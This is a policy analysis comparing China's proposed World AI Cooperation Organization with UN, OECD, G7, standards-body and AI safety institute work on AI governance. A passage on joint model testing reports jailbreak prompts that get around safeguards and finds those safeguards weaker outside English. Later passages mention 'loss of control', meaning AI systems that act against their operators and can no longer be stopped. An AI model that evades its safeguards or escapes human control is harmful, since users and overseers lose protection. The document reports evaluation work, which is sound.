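The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging in four areas. First, AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, large gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. Third, human rights, especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.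 Fourth, existing initiatives should become more coherent and complement one another, with the UN as a place to bring them together, because no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

WAICO's supporters could cite almost all of this. The co-chairs asked for more investment in the same things WAICO promises and accepted that many bodies would be involved. However, they also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as de Mooij reports in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Which institution should do what therefore remained open.

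The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution instructs them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue and on what terms.

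De Mooij writes in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the UN draws its legitimacy from including everyone, which also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. WAICO's smaller, more like-minded membership should make agreement easier, but its agreements will carry less weight with countries that did not join.

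### Comparing the work task by task

| Task | UN | WAICO | Relation on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Panel of 40 experts, with a yearly report and shorter briefs | Joint research planned | Mostly different work |
| Political discussion | Two-day Dialogue each year, open to all states and to other groups | Policy exchanges and shared positions among members | Partial overlap |
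| Capacity building | Work by UN agencies, and a new network of centres | First priority, through training, technical cooperation and research | Overlap |
| Funding | Existing resources and voluntary contributions, with a Global Fund under preparation in July 2026 | No public budget | Too early to compare |

WAICO and the Dialogue overlap less in political discussion than the table might suggest. According to 孙 and 周, WAICO intends to build "policy consensus" and share good practice. The Dialogue also exists to share good practice, but it has two days, while WAICO's Council of member governments can meet as often as it likes. Members could use WAICO to prepare joint positions before a UN meeting, which would make the UN's discussions either quicker or more polarized.

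Capacity building is difficult to fit into the view of WAICO as a supplement because both WAICO and the UN claim a leading part in it. WAICO calls it a priority. The UN General Assembly has a resolution on it, the UN's Dialogue devotes a theme to it, and the Secretary-General listed capacity first among his priorities in Shanghai.

### The training pledge and the UN's plans

Xi Jinping made the most concrete offer in his speech on 17 July. He promised that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. China would also set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the main regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI system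 that warns of dangerous weather.

The training offer provides 1,000 places a year. If China spread them evenly over roughly 130 developing countries, each would receive seven or eight a year. That could help a small regulator with a handful of technical staff considerably, but it would be too few to train a country's engineers. The value of the training also depends on details that Xi did not give, such as whether a place means a two-day seminar or a year of study. The pledge included no sum of money or promise of computing power.

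More importantly, China made these promises, not WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported them directly after the news of WAICO's creation, but it named China as the provider. The regional centres also wouldn't be limited to WAICO members. The African Union has 55 members, but only 13 African countries were among the 37 that had signed WAICO's agreement by the end of July, so a centre run with the Union would mostly serve countries outside WAICO.

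The UN's plans are broader and less certain. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Such a network connects existing institutions, so its value depends on what their governments spend on them. Guterres also said he would soon put forward recommendations for the Global Fund for AI. The Fund had therefore not reached the proposal stage in July 2026 and had no money to distribute.

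Resolution 79/325 provides nothing for training. The Assembly encouraged UN agencies to draw on the Panel and the Dialogue when helping countries build capacity, but only within their existing mandates and resources. It also invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which can pay for things like travel by delegates from poorer countries.

China's role in both efforts makes cooperation between them easier to arrange. It has nominated a centre for the UN network and leads the work on WAICO, so it could have the same centre teach courses for both. It also has a record of capacity-building work at the UN, where it and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on the subject in September 2024, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). At a forum in Xiongan in October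 2026, China released a progress report on its own action plan.

### Testing the argument

The case for WAICO as a supplement depends on three claims: the UN's new AI bodies can discuss problems but lack the money to do much about them, WAICO can deliver practical help, and that help serves goals the UN's members have already agreed on. If all three hold, WAICO fills a gap without taking anything from the UN.

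The claim about the UN's lack of money is largely correct for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", and the Panel relies on a few donors. But the claim is too sweeping for the UN as a whole. For example, the telecommunications agency ITU ran its AI for Good summit in July with 50 other UN bodies as partners, and it already trains officials. The shortage also results from decisions by member states, including China and other WAICO signatories, which could pay more into UN programmes.

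There is much less evidence that WAICO can deliver. Guo was still talking about preparations in November 2026, and WAICO had not yet demonstrated what it can do through a course or project. Experts at a closed meeting on 23 July described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that doesn't name the speakers. The experts spoke one week after the signing, which is early to judge any organization. Their remark that few African countries took part also seems inconsistent with the ten that signed on the first day.

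The same experts suggested, more convincingly, that China had built capacity abroad more by releasing open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. A university in a country that never signed the agreement can download those models as easily as one in a member state. WAICO therefore has to offer something extra, such as teachers, computing power or help adapting a model to a local language. China could supply all of these directly, as Xi's pledge shows, so WAICO's supporters need to explain what the organization adds to Chinese aid. It could bring in contributions from other members or give recipients a say in what the programmes cover.

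Whether WAICO's work would serve UN goals depends on the goal, and the fit is good for development. WAICO has promised to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals. According to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), Guo said in October that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development. This is close to the Panel's view that access alone is not enough. MAZU is a practical example. Guterres visited an exhibition on the system in Shanghai and noted that a third of the world's countries still lack early-warning systems for multiple hazards.

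WAICO fits the UN's work less well on safety and human rights. In the speech in which he praised China's open-source strategy, Guterres also called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment, protection of human rights, and human control over life-and-death decisions. WAICO's founding agreement aims at "safe" AI, but the three work priorities that 孙 and 周 report do not include testing models or protecting rights. A training programme can serve the Sustainable Development Goals without helping officials judge whether a surveillance system is lawful. WAICO could teach both safety and human rights, and the syllabus of its first courses will be better evidence of whether it does so than the founding agreement.

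The plan to match countries that need technology with suppliers could also conflict with the goal of independence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities lie mainly in the United States and China. A ministry that learns to run one supplier's system gains a useful service but may find it costly to switch later. In Geneva, Jia addressed this worry from the Chinese side, defining digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. That is an argument against American pressure, but a WAICO member could also use it to insist on choosing among several suppliers.

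The argument also depends on WAICO bringing new resources. Developing countries gain if China pays for WAICO with money it would not have given to the UN. But if that money would otherwise have gone to the Global Fund for AI, the UN loses a donor and has less say over how the help is designed. Time that officials in small foreign ministries spend on WAICO could likewise reduce the time they have for the UN's AI work. Nobody can yet measure either effect. If China contributes to the Fund once it exists, that would be a strong sign that Beijing means WAICO to supplement the UN.

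### Links by the end of 2026

WAICO had little chance to form ties of its own in 2026 because its treaty was not yet in force, so it could not conclude agreements in its own name. The Chinese government handled the contacts that did take place. In August, for example, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke in Xi'an at a UN dialogue on AI and human development, with Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed present (Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*). Such meetings show that China and the UN can work together on AI without WAICO, though WAICO could later take them over.

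When leaders met at the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to De Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models, where the White House science adviser warned against any drift toward global governance. China and the United States also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that week.

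De Mooij sees AI governance developing through groups of like-minded states, through direct dealings between the United States and China, and through the UN's universal bodies, where these efforts might eventually converge. WAICO belongs with the groups of like-minded states, even though it is open to everyone. China's willingness to deal directly with Washington on incidents suggests that it does not want to handle every question through the UN or WAICO.

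### The UN as coordinator

Several observers think the UN should connect other bodies' work and leave most of the delivery to them. One speaker at the July meeting compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, saying it should coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. Ayalew and colleagues likewise see the Dialogue as a space where governments can compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others. Speakers at the final plenary in Geneva said the UN could link G7 and G20 initiatives with its own processes, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

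Chinese scholars make a similar case. *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which Fudan University posted in May 2026, describes the UN as the actor with the greatest potential to be a central platform and "connective hub". It presents the main channel as a role the UN is still working towards, which is more cautious than diplomats' use of the phrase.

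This view of the UN as a coordinator suits WAICO because it leaves room for other organizations. But WAICO would have to tell the UN what it is doing, accept advice about duplication and perhaps leave some countries or subjects to others. Its treaty places it outside the UN system, so the UN could only ask it to do these things. The Secretary-General's office also has influence, but Guterres leaves four months before the New York session, and his successor will decide how much of that influence to use on coordination.

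The consultations before that session are an early test. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea have to find common priorities among governments that disagree about human rights and about which institutions should lead. China could use the talks to propose a division of labour, for example by offering WAICO's courses through the UN network of centres or by agreeing to report on them at the Dialogue. It could also ask other governments to recognize WAICO in the common understandings without accepting any duties in return. Governments that want the UN to coordinate capacity building would have good reason to ask for the reporting before agreeing to that recognition.

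## Overlap with the OECD, the G7 and the makers of technical standards

WAICO's mandate also covers governance rules and technical standards, which the OECD, the G7 and specialist standards bodies were already working on. Most of the texts these groups produce are voluntary, so their effect depends on what happens after governments agree on them, such as whether a parliament copies a definition into law or a company reports on its safety work.

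### How the OECD's AI Principles reach national policy

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. They cover inclusive growth and sustainable development; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations for governments cover research, skills, regulation and international cooperation. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work for the principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the text in May 2019.

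The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Brazil, were the first to adopt its AI principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Saudi Arabia joined later and is one of ten adherents outside the OECD (Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*).

Because the principles have no legal force, the OECD relies on shared definitions, comparison and advice. In 2023 it rewrote its definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition, so wording from a voluntary text now has legal force in 27 countries. The OECD also reviews how governments apply the principles. After a review in 2024, it added, among other things, that people should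 be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

Governments can compare their policies in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online database covering almost 70 countries. The OECD has also proposed definitions of AI incidents and a common way to report them, which each country can fit to its own laws. A shared taxonomy of incidents would let regulators in Brazil and Japan, for example, compare their cases. But this works only if countries use the taxonomy, and Tanner and colleagues report that the experts who met in July 2026 were still discussing how to encourage that.

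More recently, the OECD has been working with countries that do not belong to GPAI, many of them the kind WAICO wants to serve. Together they are developing an AI Policy Toolkit, part of the OECD's work plan, to help governments worldwide benefit from AI.

### GPAI and the claim to be first

GPAI started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States, India and the EU. Its expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial uses of AI. In July 2024 it combined with the OECD's AI work. The partnership now includes all OECD members, the EU and other countries, three of which (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) have also signed WAICO's agreement. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries, according to the OECD.

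Xinhua describes WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental AI organization. GPAI is older, so this is true only if "organization" means a body with its own treaty. The OECD has a treaty, but it also works on many other subjects, including taxes and schools. In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026), a Hungarian international lawyer who is otherwise cautious about WAICO's prospects, also calls it the first international organization covering AI.

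China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* makes a narrower version of the claim, describing WAICO as the first intergovernmental body open to all sovereign states that focuses on inclusive AI development. Its openness does separate WAICO from GPAI, which asks new members to commit to shared values. Any state may apply to WAICO and the treaty sets no criteria, according to an article-by-article analysis by the law professor Magliveras (2026). However, the Council has to approve each application, so openness also depends on how the existing members vote.

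Xinhua's headline also calls the organization "global". WAICO had 38 signatories in November 2026, fewer than the number of GPAI members, so "global" can only refer to who may join. The headline was also premature, because the treaty takes effect only after three ratifications, according to Magliveras, and only two were publicly known in early December.

The OECD calls its 2019 principles the first intergovernmental standard on AI. This does not conflict with the claim that the World AI Cooperation Organization is the first organization of its kind, because the principles are a text, not an organization. Being first does not show how much influence either has.

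### How a company reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process addresses companies more directly than the OECD's principles do. In its code of conduct, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to manage the risks of their systems. The G7 has no staff to monitor the code, so it asked the OECD to find a way to do so. The resulting reporting framework started in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

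Each participating company fills in a questionnaire. The original version covered topics such as how the company identifies risks, secures its information, labels AI-generated content and supports safety research (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The company must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, then publish the full report and list the company under the Hiroshima brand.

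The OECD does not check whether companies' answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove a company that stops reporting, gives false information or acts against what it reported. Since nobody inspects the companies, the OECD would probably depend on journalists, researchers or former employees to discover a false answer. The reports are still useful for comparison, because all companies answer the same questions in public.

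The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It is shorter and simpler, so that small companies can manage it, and has separate questions for organizations that develop models, build applications or only use AI. It also takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organizations promised to report.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. Many reported in both years. The OECD had named 55 organizations that pledged to report, but only about 20 of them had done so under the new version. The French developer Mistral AI was among those that had not.

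None of the 60 reports came from an organization based in a country that has signed WAICO's agreement. The framework therefore has no reports from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models people around the world download and build on. WAICO has announced no reporting system for companies, so for now it doesn't duplicate the framework or fill this gap.

Governments can support the code through a Friends Group, which is much larger than the G7. It grew from 57 countries in October 2025 to 66 in March 2026, plus the EU (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025; Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, *Minister Chea Vandeth Leads the Ministry Delegation to the 2nd Meeting*, 2026). Cambodia belongs to the Friends Group and later signed WAICO's agreement.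 Friends Group governments commit only to voluntary work, so belonging to both places little burden on them.

### What the G7 agreed at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, a month before WAICO's founders signed their treaty. Unusually, France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. The executives joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure.

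The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and the clearest results on AI concerned children. Tanner and colleagues list commitments to build safety into products from the start, to adapt AI systems to a child's age and to act together against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. The leaders also wanted to move from separate national regulations to a compatible framework "among advanced economies". Their other discussions of AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The G7 also produced an initiative on open-source AI.

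Companies can still report under the Hiroshima code even though the leaders' texts left it out. But a voluntary code depends on governments asking companies to follow it, and governments may ask less often if their leaders have moved on to other subjects.

The G7 summit in Évian overlapped little with WAICO in practice, because the G7 aimed its compatible framework at advanced economies and WAICO addresses mainly developing ones. France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, which blurs this division slightly. Kenya and Brazil were among the countries that signed in Shanghai in July.

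### WAICO's functions beside those of the OECD and G7

SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. The comparison fits some of WAICO's functions but is misleading for others. According to Magliveras, the treaty limits all of WAICO's functions to civilian AI.

| WAICO function | Work at the OECD and G7 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy exchange | OECD policy database, GPAI and AI Policy Toolkit | Same task |
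| Common technical standards | Principles and a code of conduct, but few technical details | Same task only for general guidelines |
| Interoperability | OECD guidance on making countries' rules compatible | Same task for rules, different for technology |
| Open-source cooperation | G7 initiative and OECD catalogue of tools | Similar task for other countries |
| Matching suppliers and users | No equivalent | Different task |

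The OECD and WAICO overlap most clearly in policy exchange. The OECD collects national policies, brings officials together and advises them, and WAICO's treaty provides for sharing good practice and building agreement on policy. Because of the Policy Toolkit, they even address some of the same countries. A ministry could use both, for example by drafting a law with the OECD's help and training its staff with WAICO in Shanghai, but it would have difficulty if the two gave conflicting advice on the same law.

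The OECD mostly uses "interoperability" to mean that national rules should fit together, so that companies don't face contradictory requirements in different countries. RCC describes WAICO's task as the technical one of making AI products work with one another. Magliveras lists interoperability together with governance rules and technical standards, so the treaty seems broad enough to cover either meaning.

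The OECD has called for more open-source tools for its catalogue, which helps organizations make AI trustworthy, while China has more to offer in complete open-source models. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that Beijing wants open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, to become the global default. WAICO could help members use such models, and the OECD's tools could help them test the results.

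Neither the OECD nor the G7 matches countries that need AI with suppliers. The OECD's catalogue lists tools, but a ministry that finds one there has to arrange everything else itself. Matching countries with suppliers is the function that most clearly sets WAICO apart from GPAI. According to Magliveras, WAICO's treaty allows it to earn revenue from cooperative projects, which would let it charge for such services.

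The OECD's announcements about GPAI and the Hiroshima framework contain no position on WAICO, and neither does Tanner and colleagues' account of Évian. This is partly because the summit and the launch of the new framework both came before the signing.

### How standards bodies adopt a standard

A technical standard is much more detailed than a principle. The OECD's principles include robustness, while a standard can specify which tests to run, how to record the results and who must review them, so engineers and auditors can use it directly. The main international bodies that write these standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU.

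ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, some of them private, which send experts from companies, universities and government to write the drafts. The national bodies comment on several versions before they vote. A standard normally passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In the IEC, for example, each national committee has one vote, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. China's vote therefore counts the same as a much smaller member's, though China can send more experts to write and defend proposals.

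ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but many companies follow them because customers ask for them or because certification helps them win contracts. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify that an organization meets them.

The ITU's members are governments, but companies and universities can take part in its work. Its study groups write texts called Recommendations. A purely technical one can pass after a final call for comments if nobody maintains an objection, while those that affect regulation go through a longer consultation with governments. Recommendations are not binding, but they gain force when countries include them in national rules, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Chinese organizations already use the ITU as a venue. At the ITU's July 2026 summit, a Chinese government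 research academy launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating large AI models.

Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are more closely tied to the law. The European Commission asks them for standards that support a regulation, and their joint AI committee drafts the text. National standards bodies vote on the draft, with larger countries' votes counting for more. Once it is approved, they must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

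The European committee's first AI standard was approved only in 2026, the same year the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Europe could not simply adopt the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to SESEC, Sebastian Hallensleben, who has chaired the committee, said the standard does not directly suit the AI Act because it takes a different approach to risk and regulation. Rich democracies have not fully harmonized their own standards, so WAICO would enter a field that is already divided.

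### What WAICO could do about standards

The mildest way for WAICO to harmonize standards would be to endorse existing ones. It could recommend ISO/IEC and ITU standards to its members and train officials to apply them. It could also help developing countries take part in writing new ones, since countries that don't take part have to accept the choices others make. CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* makes a similar case for participation, noting that digital standards are not neutral because they contain choices about competition and governance.

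WAICO could also prepare common positions before votes in other organizations. In the ISO and IEC system, a quarter of the votes cast can block a draft, so a well-organized group of countries would have some power. But not all WAICO signatories vote in the AI committee, and the national standards bodies that do vote may not follow their foreign ministries. Coordination would be easier at the ITU, where governments are members. Other countries might object to such a bloc, though European governments also coordinate their positions.

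WAICO could write its own standards. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported in 2025 that Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, expected the organization to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. The Council would have to adopt them. Magliveras writes that the Council first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members in attendance. A single member therefore could not veto a guideline. If all 38 signatories joined and the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough to adopt one.

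The treaty's language fits coordinating technical standards better than writing them. In Magliveras's paraphrase, WAICO is to align and coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Standards must exist before countries can align them. RCC's word is "harmonizing," which also usually means bringing existing standards closer together. However, the treaty doesn't rule out new standards, and a general guideline from the Council could gradually become more technical.

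Officials' statements also point to coordination, though less firmly. Li Qiang spoke in 2025 of coordinating standards as well as policies, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Ma's remark about drafting guidelines dates from the same period. The 2026 work priorities do not include standards. WAICO does have a reason to work with the existing standards organizations, because it has promised to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, which calls on them to collaborate on compatible AI standards (ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*).

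Some commentators expect WAICO to do more. According to China Policy, a Chinese research institute describes it as a place to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and how transparent algorithms should be. That would bring it close to work the EU and the OECD have already done. The institute also mentions a dedicated fund for training and computing, but neither the coordination nor the fund is among the priorities that officials have announced. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles, but the functions he lists include no power to bind members.

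WAICO could affect standards without adopting any text. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, argues that norms may spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. If a ministry built its services on a Chinese model and trained its engineers to maintain it, the model's data formats, safety settings and test methods would become the ministry's working standards, even if its officials had never voted on them. WAICO's role in matching countries with suppliers may therefore matter more for standards than the clause on standards. Blablová adds that WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models.

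### Sovereignty and human rights in the principles

WAICO and the OECD use much of the same vocabulary. Both want AI that is human-centred, safe and trustworthy, and both support development. The OECD's first principle includes inclusive growth, and its text refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. According to Magliveras, WAICO's treaty aims to close the gap in access to AI and to promote ethical AI.

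The OECD and WAICO differ over what else deserves protection. The OECD asks those who build or use AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values". These include privacy, non-discrimination, labour rights and freedom of expression. According to SESEC's outline of the agreement, WAICO respects national sovereignty and the diversity of civilizations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes WAICO's outlook as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The ministry's summary does not mention human rights or democracy, and Hárs noticed the same omission in other early statements about WAICO.

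Human rights principles concern how governments and companies treat people, while sovereignty principles concern how states treat one another. A government can easily accept both when it buys a weather-warning system, but the two conflict if it uses facial recognition to track protesters. Its critics could cite the OECD's human rights principle, and the government could reply that its choice of technology is a domestic matter.

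However, China has accepted the OECD's language before. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from them. The G20 text also asks for respect for human rights and democratic values. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 and have signed WAICO's agreement. A member that wanted human rights in a WAICO guideline could propose the G20 wording, and China, if it objected, would have to explain why it no longer accepted that wording.

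## WAICO, the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits

A standard for robust AI is of little use unless someone tests AI systems against it. Several governments have assigned this testing to AI safety institutes, which have compared their methods through an international network since November 2024. WAICO's treaty also includes a promise of safe AI, so WAICO could in principle test models too, or bring the institutes' methods to countries without an institute.

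### How the institutes test models together

Britain and the United States announced the first institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The network first met in San Francisco a year later and ran its first joint test around that time. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, the ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method and in how each team hosted the model changed the scores, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model even if neither made a mistake.

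Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes wrote and translated more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The institutes also found that AI graders misjudged some answers, so people still had to check them. The languages included Farsi, Kiswahili and Malay, which are official languages in Iran, Tanzania and Brunei. All three countries have signed WAICO's agreement, but none belongs to the network.

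A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. One group of institutes looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cyberattacks. The organizers were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking the models, because the methods were still new.

The members of the network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member wants to use the network to promote "gold-standard measurement science" and US interests (NIST, 2026). The new name fits both the network's work, which is mostly about measurement, and the American government's preference for talking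 about adoption and security.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It takes evaluators through a test in order:

1. Decide why the test is needed and define exactly which ability it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions. It should not be so easy that all the leading models get top marks, and the model should not have seen the answers in training.
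3. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. Evaluators call this elicitation, and without it they can miss an ability that a determined user would find.
4. Run the test, keep records, look for bugs and compare a sample of the automatic scores with human judgements.

The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. These tests would reveal the most about misuse and loss of control, so the network's agreed methods are still most developed where the stakes are lower. The members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI.

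The guide is public and aimed at independent evaluators, including those in countries outside the network. The French institute has also published advice for evaluators with little money or staff. It recommends starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and running cheap tests before expensive ones. A regulator in a WAICO country could use both documents without permission, but it would lack people who know how to apply them, as well as access to closed models before release. The American and British institutes get that access through agreements with developers. The network cannot compel a company to submit a model or withdraw one.

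### The safety report and the summits

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, leads the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to the report, and some 30 governments, including China's, have helped to fill its advisory panel.

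The safety report recommends no policies and has influence because it gives governments a common account of the evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in July 2026 saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of the report. The safety report and the UN Scientific Panel's report cover many of the same problems, including biological risks, cyberattacks and deepfake harassment. Both find gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before a system's release.

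| Summit | Date | Main results for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain | November 2023 | Joint declaration on serious risks; work on the safety report begins |
| Seoul, South Korea | May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, make safety commitments; governments agree to link their institutes |
| Paris, France | February 2025 | Statement on inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain do not sign |
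| New Delhi, India | February 2026 | Declaration mainly on access, growth and social benefits |
| Geneva, Switzerland | Planned for 2027 | Not yet known |

The summits have moved away from catastrophic risk and toward access and investment, which brings them closer to WAICO's agenda. Most of the technical safety work that began at Bletchley and Seoul now happens through the institutes and the safety report. WAICO has no announced role in either, or in preparing the Geneva summit. Each host decides whom to invite, so Switzerland could invite WAICO's Secretariat if it exists by then.

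### What the treaty and Xi's speech promise

Article 2 of WAICO's treaty lists four purposes. In Magliveras's summary, the last is to address AI risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". His list of WAICO's functions under Article 3 does not include testing models, reporting incidents or restricting developers.

Testing would be the easiest work for WAICO to add. WAICO is allowed to share good practice, coordinate technical standards and strengthen scientific cooperation, and the Council could set up a working group on evaluation under any of these headings. The treaty lets WAICO accept contributions from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, but a group that tested models made by WAICO's donors would need a stricter rule.

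The text provides less basis for incident reporting. A member could tell the others about an accident as part of sharing good practice, but would have no duty to. The text provides even less basis for limits on developers, because WAICO has no stated power over companies.

Like WAICO, the safety institute network cannot limit developers. The American executive order of June 2026 relies on developers' consent. According to Tanner and colleagues, developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU is the main exception among the network's members, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

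Xi went further than the treaty in his speech at the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He added that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". "Loss of control" usually refers to AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and that people can no longer stop. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the passage on human control but omits the sentence about loss of control.

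Xi did not assign any of these tasks to WAICO. He discussed risk in a passage about what all countries should do, and mentioned WAICO later, when he listed China's contributions to other countries. The pledges that followed were for training, application centres and weather warnings. In the passage on risk, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

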